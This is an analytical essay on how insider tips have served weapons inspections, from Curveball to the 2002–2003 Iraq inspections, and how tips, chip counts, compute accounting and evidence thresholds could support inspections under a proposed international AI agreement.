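An Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq had built germ-weapons plants on trucks. The Germans shared his reports, under the code name Curveball, with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the declassified evidence on what happened next.

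The CIA never spoke to Curveball, the Iraqi defector, before the war. He had spoken partly in Arabic and partly in English, but the agency worked from English translations of German texts. The only American official who had met him suspected he might be an alcoholic and was not sure he was who he claimed to be. German intelligence refused to vouch for his information. Some CIA officers raised these problems in late 2002, but the agency's weapons analysts, who had already relied on him in a formal estimate, defended him.

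On 5 February 2003, Powell told the Security Council that an Iraqi defector had given an eyewitness account of the mobile plants and that other sources had corroborated it. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, later wrote that he had asked what else supported the claim and was told that nothing did. He also said he had warned the agency's director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. According to an officer's account in the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told investigators that he did not recall a warning.

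After the invasion of Iraq, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that they had found mobile weapons laboratories, but the State Department's own analysts disagreed and were right. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, called the assessment of Iraq's weapons a "major intelligence failure". It blamed the failure on biological weapons mainly on reliance on the informant Curveball.

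His story was also hard for inspectors to test. They could rule out a laboratory in a particular building by searching it, but a truck might be anywhere in the country. UN inspectors asked Iraq for photographs of its mobile facilities and discussed random road checks with helicopters, but Blix said that no police force they consulted could offer a good model.

### Three false alarms without an insider

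In the summer of 1993 the United States claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied this, and the ship spent weeks at sea because ports would not admit it. Saudi and Chinese officials then searched the cargo at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found neither chemical. The United States said it had acted in good faith and refused to apologise. It never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mistake began with a person, an intercepted message or a shipping document.

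The second false alarm led to an attack rather than a search. In August 1998, after bombs had killed more than 200 people at American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Officials mainly cited a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. They said it contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The agent supplied physical evidence but didn't know what happened inside the factory. People who had worked at or visited it described an ordinary maker of medicines, and no convincing evidence of weapons work has emerged. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed one. Al-Shifa counts as a false alarm because the accusation lacks support, although no inspection disproved it.

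Inspectors did visit the third site, Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In 1998 American agencies suspected, mainly from satellite pictures of digging, that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain there. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. According to the Arms Control Association, it dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States offered a pilot potato-growing project and continued to send food.

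The US government insisted that the food was humanitarian. Press reports mentioned a confidential promise of 500,000 tons in exchange for the inspections, and North Korea had reportedly asked for a million, as the Arms Control Association also recounted. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* estimates that North Korea received 600,000 tons after the visit, worth about $300 million, the amount it had originally demanded. *Foreign Assistance* (2000), by the US government's auditors at GAO, links only the new bilateral project, a "modest step", to the access agreement. Some of the food would probably have gone to North Korea anyway, so $300 million is an upper estimate of the price of the inspections.

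Fourteen Americans went to the site in May 1999 and spent most of three days measuring and filming the tunnels. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found the complex still empty a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Satellite images had correctly shown a large underground complex but could not reveal its purpose. A construction worker might have told the Americans that the tunnels were empty and made the negotiations unnecessary.

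### Intelligence leads in Iraq, 2002–2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and stayed until March 2003, just before the invasion. Their work is the closest thing to a systematic test of intelligence leads. Blix now led the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

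Most of these visits did not follow a lead. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that governments had suggested about 100 sites and that his inspectors had time to visit about 30. They found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. In 2003 he had said only three of the sites supplied by intelligence services yielded anything.

British officials described their own leads more favourably. They told the Iraq Inquiry that they had passed on 30 pieces of intelligence about 19 sites, and that inspectors had visited about ten of those sites and found something at four. Blix told the inquiry that it should ask what the inspectors had found at those four.

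| Leads counted | Sites visited | Sites with any find | Sites with banned weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments' leads (Blix) | About 30 of about 100 | 3 | 0 |
| British leads (British officials) | About 10 of 19 | 4 | 0 |

The British leads were part of Blix's total, so the two counts of finds can both be right only if they use different definitions of a find. Both include a stash of nuclear documents in a scientist's home and some undeclared missile engines. The British count also includes two illegal imports unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. In a 2004 account published by the IAEA, Blix listed a set of empty chemical warheads as the third find, but by 2010 he said that the inspectors had found those themselves, at a site that Iraq had declared.

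For the same few months of inspections, the hit rate is therefore 40% for the British leads if any irregularity counts, 10% for all the leads by Blix's 2003 count, about 7% if the warheads are excluded, and zero if only actual weapons count. Blix's stricter test seems fairer, since the governments had not sent him to look for smuggled engine parts. But an inspectorate enforcing a ban on secret imports could reasonably count those finds as successes.

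These figures don't show how often insiders were right either, because they include leads from satellites and nobody has published the results separately. Blix said some leads came from satellites and many from defectors, and the Iraq Inquiry records that Britain's came from both human sources and satellite pictures. Blix advised treating defectors' information with prudence, as he thought experienced intelligence officers did. The inspectors also had little chance to hear from insiders who still lived in Iraq. They asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and held 14, and Blix assumed the government would find out what people said even in those.

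### Why the record gives no hit rate

The best-known tips are a poor sample because people remember the ones that exposed a huge programme or helped start a war. Hardly anyone remembers the page that someone faxed to inspectors in April 1995. It supposedly came from an Iraqi weapons committee, but Kamel and the IAEA both judged it a forgery. Two months later, officials told Saddam Hussein that a "traitor" had falsely reported to the UN that Iraq still had missiles, according to the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). Government files must contain many more such reports, some true and some false.

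Even for the Iraqi leads, which someone counted, the share that were right could fall anywhere in a wide range. If three of the 30 visited sites yielded something, the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 70 were empty, to 73%, if every one of them held something. Inspectors presumably did not choose their 30 at random, so 10% is not a safe guess for the rest. Usually nobody checks the remaining sites later, but Blix said in June 2003, after the invasion, that American teams had probably been to them and had not found them helpful either, which suggests a figure near the bottom of the range.

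When an inspection finds nothing, it can also mean either that there was nothing to find or that the material was hidden, and before the invasion of Iraq British officials strongly favoured the second explanation. In February 2003 defence intelligence staff reported that at least two inspections had missed concealed material, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. They also believed that Iraq never left weapons material in one place for more than 24 hours. Anyone who accepts that in advance can dismiss every empty building, so no inspection can count as evidence against the tip.

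That month Blix suggested to British ministers that the missing chemical and biological agents might not exist. On 18 March the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the idea that Iraq had destroyed its weapons was "palpably absurd". The inspectors' failure to find the agents was evidence that they did not exist, but governments treated it as a weakness of the inspections. It would also have been a mistake to treat an empty site as proof that nothing had been hidden, since the camp at Abu Gharaib had held enrichment equipment three days before inspectors found it empty.

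The record also leaves out insiders who said nothing. Biopreparat operated for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. Iraq's nuclear programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, but Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member giving the IAEA data that warranted a special inspection there before the war. Perhaps no insider spoke, or someone did and a government dropped the report. These cases don't show how often insiders stay silent or how often their tips are right, and people designing a treaty that relies on insiders need to know both.

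### What the accurate reports had in common

Pasechnik, Alibek, the Iraqi engineer and Kamel had all worked in the programmes they described, and three of the four were senior enough to know about work well outside their own offices. Curveball claimed similar experience, so a claim of direct knowledge is weak evidence until someone has confirmed the person's job, dates and workplace. The agencies that used his story most had not confirmed these details. Natanz only partly fits this pattern, because nobody has publicly established how close the group's sources were to the work.

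The accurate reports also fitted evidence the source could not have arranged. The engineer's story explained the transformers at Tarmiya and the discs in the satellite pictures, and the exiles' report on Natanz matched a large construction site that others could photograph. Curveball's supporters believed they had corroboration too, but much of it was hearsay. Reports corroborate one another only if they do not all go back to the same person or rumour.

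Being able to question the source directly also mattered. British and American officials could return to Pasechnik and Alibek with new questions, and UN officials could show Kamel a suspect document. CIA officers could not do this with Curveball, and no one could do it with the informant in Tucker's fictional case.

The successful tips also concerned large programmes, with institutes, factories and thousands of employees. None led inspectors to a small hidden stockpile. Even Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, could not say where two missile launchers were. The record is therefore less encouraging for a treaty that has to catch small projects.

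All four named or described defectors whose tips were right had left their countries before they spoke to foreign officials. Leaving gave them time to talk and some protection, but also a reason to make themselves valuable to their hosts. Curveball had the same reason when he asked for asylum, so fleeing does not show that a source is telling the truth.

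## What could inspectors establish at a data center or laboratory at short notice?

Inspectors who arrived at short notice could count AI chips reliably, because large numbers of chips are hard to move, but governments have the least need for insider tips about chip numbers. Inspectors could find out how the chips had been used the month before only if someone had kept trustworthy records. They could seldom prove that a small team had done forbidden research.

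The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 24 hours, officials from a member state may search vehicles and people leaving the site, whereas inspectors under the Convention may not search people.

### An undeclared cluster of chips

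Suppose a technician reports that a warehouse contains undeclared AI chips. If the cluster exceeds the draft's limit of 16 H100s, it is a violation whatever it is used for, so inspectors would not have to read any files. Anyone who gets inside would recognize a data center by its server racks and cooling equipment.

How much governments would need the technician depends on the size of the cluster. In the table, the times and the ease of detection come from Scher and colleagues, and most of the outward signs come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

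| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Outward signs | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 100 megawatts of power, large buildings | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | About 10 megawatts, cooling towers or large chillers | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 1 megawatt, chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Starting to become difficult |
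| 16 | 2 years | Two servers | Difficult |

The times are based on chips running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that speed, each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because two years is impractically long for training one model.

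The most worrying clusters have between 100 and 1,000 chips. They could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days to four months, and from outside they look like ordinary commercial buildings. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software searching satellite pictures for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Sales records are more useful for finding out who bought chips than where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, although it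 was looking only for large sites.

Hiding a dangerous cluster may also get easier. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. The draft's research ban is meant to stop this trend.

Operators could not remove a large cluster unnoticed within 24 hours. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, so workers would have to remove one every 69 seconds. A thousand chips fill only 125 servers, which a well-prepared crew might load onto trucks overnight if no foreign officials had reached the gates. A cluster of 100 chips may already be in a container that a truck can tow away. In 1991, Iraqi officials cleared much bulkier equipment from Abu Gharaib in only three days.

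Inspectors could still find some evidence of a data center after its servers had been removed. Heavy power cables and cooling units take longer to remove than servers, and the electricity company has its own record of the site's power use. A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw constant power, so the record could support a tip without proving it.

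If the chips are still there, inspectors can start counting them at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement, says in its *Summary* of verification methods that states could introduce such counts almost immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method in which inspectors compare the number of chips and a random sample of serial numbers with the owner's inventory, and check that the machines work.

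A 2026 American indictment shows why it matters to check that the machines work. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

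A count at a declared site can also help confirm a tip about a hidden one. The draft requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and to announce transfers 14 days ahead. If an insider says 1,000 chips went from a data center to a warehouse, inspectors can check whether the data center has fewer chips than its register lists, even if someone has since emptied the warehouse. This does not work for chips that never appeared on a register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

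A set of 16 chips is legal on its own, but the draft forbids linking several such sets to train a model together. Ten linked sets would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 73 days if they lost no speed by working together. To prove that violation, inspectors who found one set would need network records or an insider who knew where the other nine were.

### A forbidden training run at a declared data center

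If an engineer reports that a declared data center secretly trained a forbidden model last month, the evidence will be the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code and data that produced it, and records of what the machines did. Counting chips will not help, because the chips are legal.

Much of this can disappear within an hour. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move it in about 27 minutes. An operator with 24 hours' notice could send the model abroad and erase the original long before the inspectors arrived. An employee could also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

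Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator could not secretly alter, and someone would have to start keeping them before the tip arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, then work out whether the unverified chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

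The margin for error is small at a large site. Ten thousand H100s take 28 hours to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 4% of a 30-day month. If inspectors could convincingly account for 95% of the month from a log, the remaining time would still be long enough for a violation. At a site with 100,000 chips, three unexplained hours would be long enough.

Inspectors can test the log by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Suppose all entries cover equal amounts of work, 4% of them are false, and a rerun always exposes a false one. If inspectors pick 75 entries at random, their chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.96<sup>75</sup>, or about 95%. An insider who could name the day of the forbidden run would spare them most of these reruns.

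Measuring power is one way to check chips without reading their contents. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model, and used those recordings to build a detector that flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, the detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

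This is the most encouraging technical result so far, but it comes from one chip and a very small model, and the disguises were not tailored to the detector. Kimpson also found that the method can fail without warning if the original recordings are not honest. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips triggering alarms together, which would presumably happen during a large training run. Inspectors also can't use a probe they install on arrival to detect work done before then.

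*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests preserving evidence of past activity by recording a timestamped hash of all data that enters or leaves a data center. A hash is a short code computed from data, and practically any change to the data produces a different code. The operator would keep the data secret but would later have to show, on request, that its declared work matches the hashes. If it had sent a secret model abroad, it would have to explain two terabytes of outgoing traffic, even if it had erased every copy on the site.

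The draft by Scher and colleagues would place all declared clusters under continuous monitoring, through options such as resident inspectors, cameras and sensors. Many useful tips might then concern the monitoring itself. An employee could report that someone had moved a camera or bypassed a sensor, and inspectors could check that in an afternoon.

When inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the chips' owner can switch them off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. The draft includes a similar rule. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without learning any secrets, but the owner loses the use of it, and inspectors still do not know what it was doing before the shutdown.

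### Forbidden research in an ordinary laboratory

Suppose a researcher reports that colleagues are violating the draft by secretly developing a cheaper way to train general-purpose AI. This work may need very little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis that found developers had produced about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He calls that amount "effectively undetectable".

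Eight H100s are half the draft's limit, so the laboratory's hardware could be legal, and the violation would be in how the researchers used it.

The evidence would consist of code, experiment records, notes, messages and what people remember. Scher points out that research is difficult and researchers benefit from writing things down, so they often leave a written record. He suggests international warrants to search buildings, files and computers, possibly with approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. But a researcher can delete a folder in seconds, and inspectors could not reach an encrypted copy on a server abroad.

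Even intact files may be hard to interpret. A nerve agent is banned in almost any quantity outside a few permitted uses. The draft, however, allows research on specific applications, so code that trains a model more efficiently might belong to a permitted medical project or to a forbidden general one. Inspectors would need enough expertise to tell which, and two honest experts might disagree.

Inspectors can also gather evidence without relying on files, by questioning members of a team separately about what they worked on and looking for contradictions. In Scher's proposal, however, the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Iraqi scientists had reason to fear that kind of oversight in 2003. Polygraphs are unlikely to solve the problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

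If a search fails, inspectors may still have a later chance to discover the research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to build a powerful model must eventually test its method on more chips. Under the draft, monitored training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations may use only techniques from an approved list. If the team tests its new method at a declared data center, inspectors who review the code may recognise that it is new. The team could avoid this by using a hidden cluster.

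Automation may reduce the number of insiders who could report a secret project. Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts. Automation might also help inspectors, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. But inspectors could monitor only the AI systems running on chips they knew about.

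Insiders thus matter most for small clusters and for research, where physical evidence is weakest. Satellites can find a site with 100,000 chips without a tip, and inspectors can confirm it days later. For a secret team of six, a tip may be the only lead, and the team could destroy nearly all the confirming evidence before inspectors arrived. A negative result is also less informative for such a team, because inspectors learn very little from a clean laptop. By contrast, if a tip describes 10,000 chips and inspectors find a hall with no heavy power supply, the tip was almost certainly wrong.

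### What happens if the host may cover its computers

Inspections of data centers and AI laboratories would be nearly useless under the managed-access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host remove sensitive papers from offices, cover computers, log them off and turn off devices that display data. Inspectors can tolerate these limits at a chemical plant because the best evidence is in tanks, pipes and soil, but at an AI laboratory the host would be entitled to hide almost all the evidence.

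The host would still have to offer other proof of its innocence. The annex suggests partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. That may be enough to show that a covered object is a pump and not a bomb, but a server looks the same whether it holds a forbidden model or a payroll database.

Other rules in the annex would also cause problems. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. They can usually tell from a label or a quick test whether a drum of solvent is relevant, but they may have to read the files on a disk to find out, which is what the owner wants to prevent.

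Chemical weapons inspectors can analyze samples in a way that reveals only whether a listed chemical is present. An AI treaty could borrow this idea, but it would need an equivalent test for computers that reveals only whether a model violates the treaty.

### Why governments and companies would resist

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their files. An inspector at a chemical plant may learn something about how it works, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, which may have been very expensive to train. The 27 minutes in which an operator could hide a model would also be enough for a dishonest inspector to steal it.

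*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the theft of models, data and code as a central risk, and warns that careless verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power. Training data may include medical records, banking data or classified documents. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, staff therefore have only supervised access to the data behind monitored training runs, and what they look at is recorded. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the training facility.

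That rule protects owners but also prevents inspectors from sending a suspicious disk to an outside laboratory. They would have to finish their analysis on site, using equipment that both sides accepted.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI. Their draft agreement offers such sites more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This might make the agreement acceptable to the military, but a military site is an obvious place for a government to hide a forbidden project. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

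### Checks that reveal only the answer

Researchers have proposed several ways to check whether a training run stayed within the treaty's limit without exposing the model. The best known is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed environment that even the computer's owner cannot look into, and uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement identifying the program. The two sides could agree on a program that examines a model and its training records and reports only whether the run complied.

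Some AI chips already have this feature, but MIRI warns that they may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The suspected state would have the chips in its own building, and if its engineers extracted the secret key, they could forge the signed statements. A government also may not trust a chip that a company in a rival country designed.

Jointly secured computers would avoid some of this. Two rival states could jointly build a small data center, examine its hardware and guard it. Inspectors could use it to re-run a sample of declared jobs, and only the verdict would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". States would also have to build them years ahead, because they could not set one up within 24 hours of a tip.

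A third device could sit beside each AI chip. In one design, a secure processor takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work the owner has declared. The processor sits inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips themselves, and still expected good ones to take two to five years.

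To check research, Scher suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and notes and report only possible violations. This would be much faster than human review and reveal less to the inspectors. But they would need proof that the system had been given all the files, and that nobody had manipulated it to miss a violation.

A simpler approach is for a treaty to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could verify by checking the network equipment, without seeing any code. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips were slow, the groups could still run models to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think such a limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, though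 better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

In late 2026, states could count chips, inspect cables and confirm that machines were off, but they could not yet rely on a sealed yes-or-no answer from a hostile state's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring to detect deception, and the scheme's designers consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

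Harack and colleagues similarly judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work the most readily available options.

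Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Most of the technical methods work only on chips that inspectors already know about, so they offer little help with a hidden server or a researcher's notebook. In those cases inspectors would depend mainly on what people tell them, and a few loyal colleagues who had agreed on a story might tell them nothing useful.

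## How strong should the evidence be before inspectors are sent?

A believable tip from one insider can justify an inspection if inspectors have a good chance of finding the violation, but it needs corroboration first if the evidence is easy to hide or erase. No treaty sets its evidence threshold this way. Existing rules range from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets no standard of proof, to a nuclear treaty that appears to rule out any request based on a tip alone.

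### What the existing rules require

| Rule | What must exist before an inspection | Could one insider's tip be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A "concern", with "all appropriate information" behind it | Yes, if a state adopts it |
| IAEA special inspection | Information from the state that is "not adequate" for the agency's work | Possibly, if it convinces the agency |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Monitoring data or lawfully obtained technical information | Apparently not |
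| US warrant for a challenge inspection that a site's owner refuses | Probable cause | Sometimes, usually with corroboration |
| Draft AI agreement | "Credible information" | Unclear |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the test is the requesting state's concern. The IAEA instead considers whether the inspected state has given it enough information, so a tip helps if it shows that a declaration is wrong or incomplete.

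The IAEA's approach would suit many insiders at AI companies. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who knows of no violation may still know something that contradicts a declaration. For example, a technician might have installed 12,000 chips in a hall where the register lists only 10,000. She could report the difference without accusing anyone of building a forbidden model, and inspectors could check her report by counting the chips.

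The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", but its article on inspections does not define "credible". A later article uses similar wording to allow much graver action. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, a state may sabotage or even bomb the hardware, though normally only after milder measures such as sanctions. "Evidence" may be meant as a higher standard than "information", but the agreement should not rely on that one word to separate the two thresholds. A government that received a letter from an engineer could not tell from the text whether it justified an inspection, an attack or neither.

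### Why the test-ban treaty leaves out insiders

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article IV, paragraph 37, a request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both (CTBTO, 2023). States must have obtained the national information in line with international law.

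An insider's account seems to fit neither category. FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the text, gives "national technical means" a broad meaning, but all its examples are equipment, such as satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations.

The negotiating history supports the narrow reading. *Unfinished Business*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that the United States wanted to allow any kind of data. China and Pakistan, which both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, wanted to exclude all national sources. Russia would accept some national data but not intercepted communications or human sources, which it regarded as espionage. Negotiators understood the final wording about international law to exclude espionage. An employee who volunteers information is not necessarily a spy, but he is still offering testimony, not technical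 information.

A tip could still tell a government which day's seismic records to examine, and those records could then support a request. Once there is a valid request, the organisation's Director-General must also pass on any further information that a member state provides about the event before the council votes. This means an insider's report could influence the vote, even though it could not have triggered it.

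The treaty can be this strict because nuclear explosions are hard to conceal. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect radioactive particles. A small team working on a better way to train AI models produces no such signal. An AI treaty that copied paragraph 37 would exclude tips in the cases where inspectors have little other evidence.

The final test-ban treaty requires 30 of the council's 51 votes to approve an inspection, whatever the evidence. A compromise that the negotiators dropped might suit an AI treaty better. France proposed accepting both international and national data but giving them different weight, and Australia suggested a different voting procedure for requests that relied only on national sources. An AI treaty could make an inspection easier to approve if power records or satellite pictures support the request, and harder if the request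 rests on a tip alone.

### What an American judge would want to know

A request that satisfies the Chemical Weapons Convention may still fail in an American court. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the owner of a site may refuse inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then seek a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs only an administrative warrant, which doesn't require any suspicion of the owner. The judge must issue one if, among other things, the site is subject to routine inspection and the inspectorate selected it by the proper procedure.

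For a challenge inspection, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. It must give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has broken the law implementing the treaty. American officials could therefore have to argue a foreign government's case against an American company, possibly with evidence that the foreign government has deliberately kept vague.

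Even strong evidence might not be enough, because the U.S. Code also lets the president refuse any facility inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right. A country that wrote the same exception into its law on AI inspections could use it to keep inspectors out of the military data centers that worry its rivals.

American courts have long experience deciding when to believe informants. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. According to the letter, the wife would drive to Florida, the husband would fly down a few days later, and he would drive the car back full of drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida, stayed in a room registered in his wife's name and set off north by car the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and officers found about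 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

Earlier cases had required the police to show separately how an informant knew something and why he was credible. The Supreme Court replaced this with a single judgement of all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. The test was whether there was a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. The letter was wrong about one detail, because the wife travelled back with her husband instead of flying home. But it had correctly predicted movements that a stranger would be unlikely to know about.

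In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that police cannot search someone on an anonymous tip just because the tip describes him accurately. The tip must also be reliable in its claim that he is doing something illegal. A caller had told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found someone who matched the description, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful, although the caller was right and the police needed only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. Anyone at the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the match did not show that the caller knew about the gun.

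The same distinction applies to tips about weapons. In Tucker's fictional case, the infrared pictures of night work fit the worker's story, but the complex could also be working at night to fill a large order for weedkiller. The intercepted call about a nerve-agent ingredient is better corroboration, though that ingredient might also have an innocent use at a complex that makes agricultural chemicals. The tip and the call together might well persuade an American judge, but the tip and the pictures probably would not.

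An informant's job also affects how much he could know. Baker and colleagues list the employees likely to know about each kind of violation. Builders, security guards, suppliers and purchasing staff might all know about an undeclared data center. Fewer people would know that a declared data center had secretly run a forbidden computation. They would mainly be the researchers and engineers involved, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the computers. A guard who describes a secret training run in detail should therefore have to explain how he learned of it.

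These cases are only a rough guide for a treaty, because American search law protects individuals from their own government, while a treaty has to protect states from one another. The court in *Gates* also declined to say how high a "fair probability" must be. A council deciding whether to send inspectors would need a way to weigh the harm of a mistaken inspection against the danger of doing nothing.

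### A rule for deciding when to inspect

A simple calculation makes that trade-off explicit. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that there is a violation at the site;
- *d*, the chance that an inspection detects a violation if there is one;
- *L*, the loss averted by detecting it;
- *k*, the cost of the inspection;
- *F*, the added cost of a false alarm, such as retaliation or damage to the treaty's reputation.

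An inspection averts the loss only if there is a violation and inspectors detect it, so its expected benefit is *pdL*. It always costs *k*, and it costs a further *F* if the site is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The inspection is therefore worthwhile if

*pdL* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives the threshold:

*p* > (*k* + *F*) ÷ (*dL* + *F*)

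The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 similar sites are breaking a treaty, which makes 200 violators and 9,800 innocent sites. Named insiders report 30% of the violators, or 60 sites. Through error or malice, they also report 1% of the innocent sites, or 98. Of the 158 sites with a tip, 60 are violators, so a tip raises the probability of a violation from 2% to 38%.

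Suppose investigators look for corroboration that is five times as likely to turn up at a guilty site as at an innocent one. They might find it at half of the 60 guilty sites and a tenth of the 98 innocent ones, leaving about 30 guilty sites and 10 innocent ones. A corroborated tip is then right about 75% of the time.

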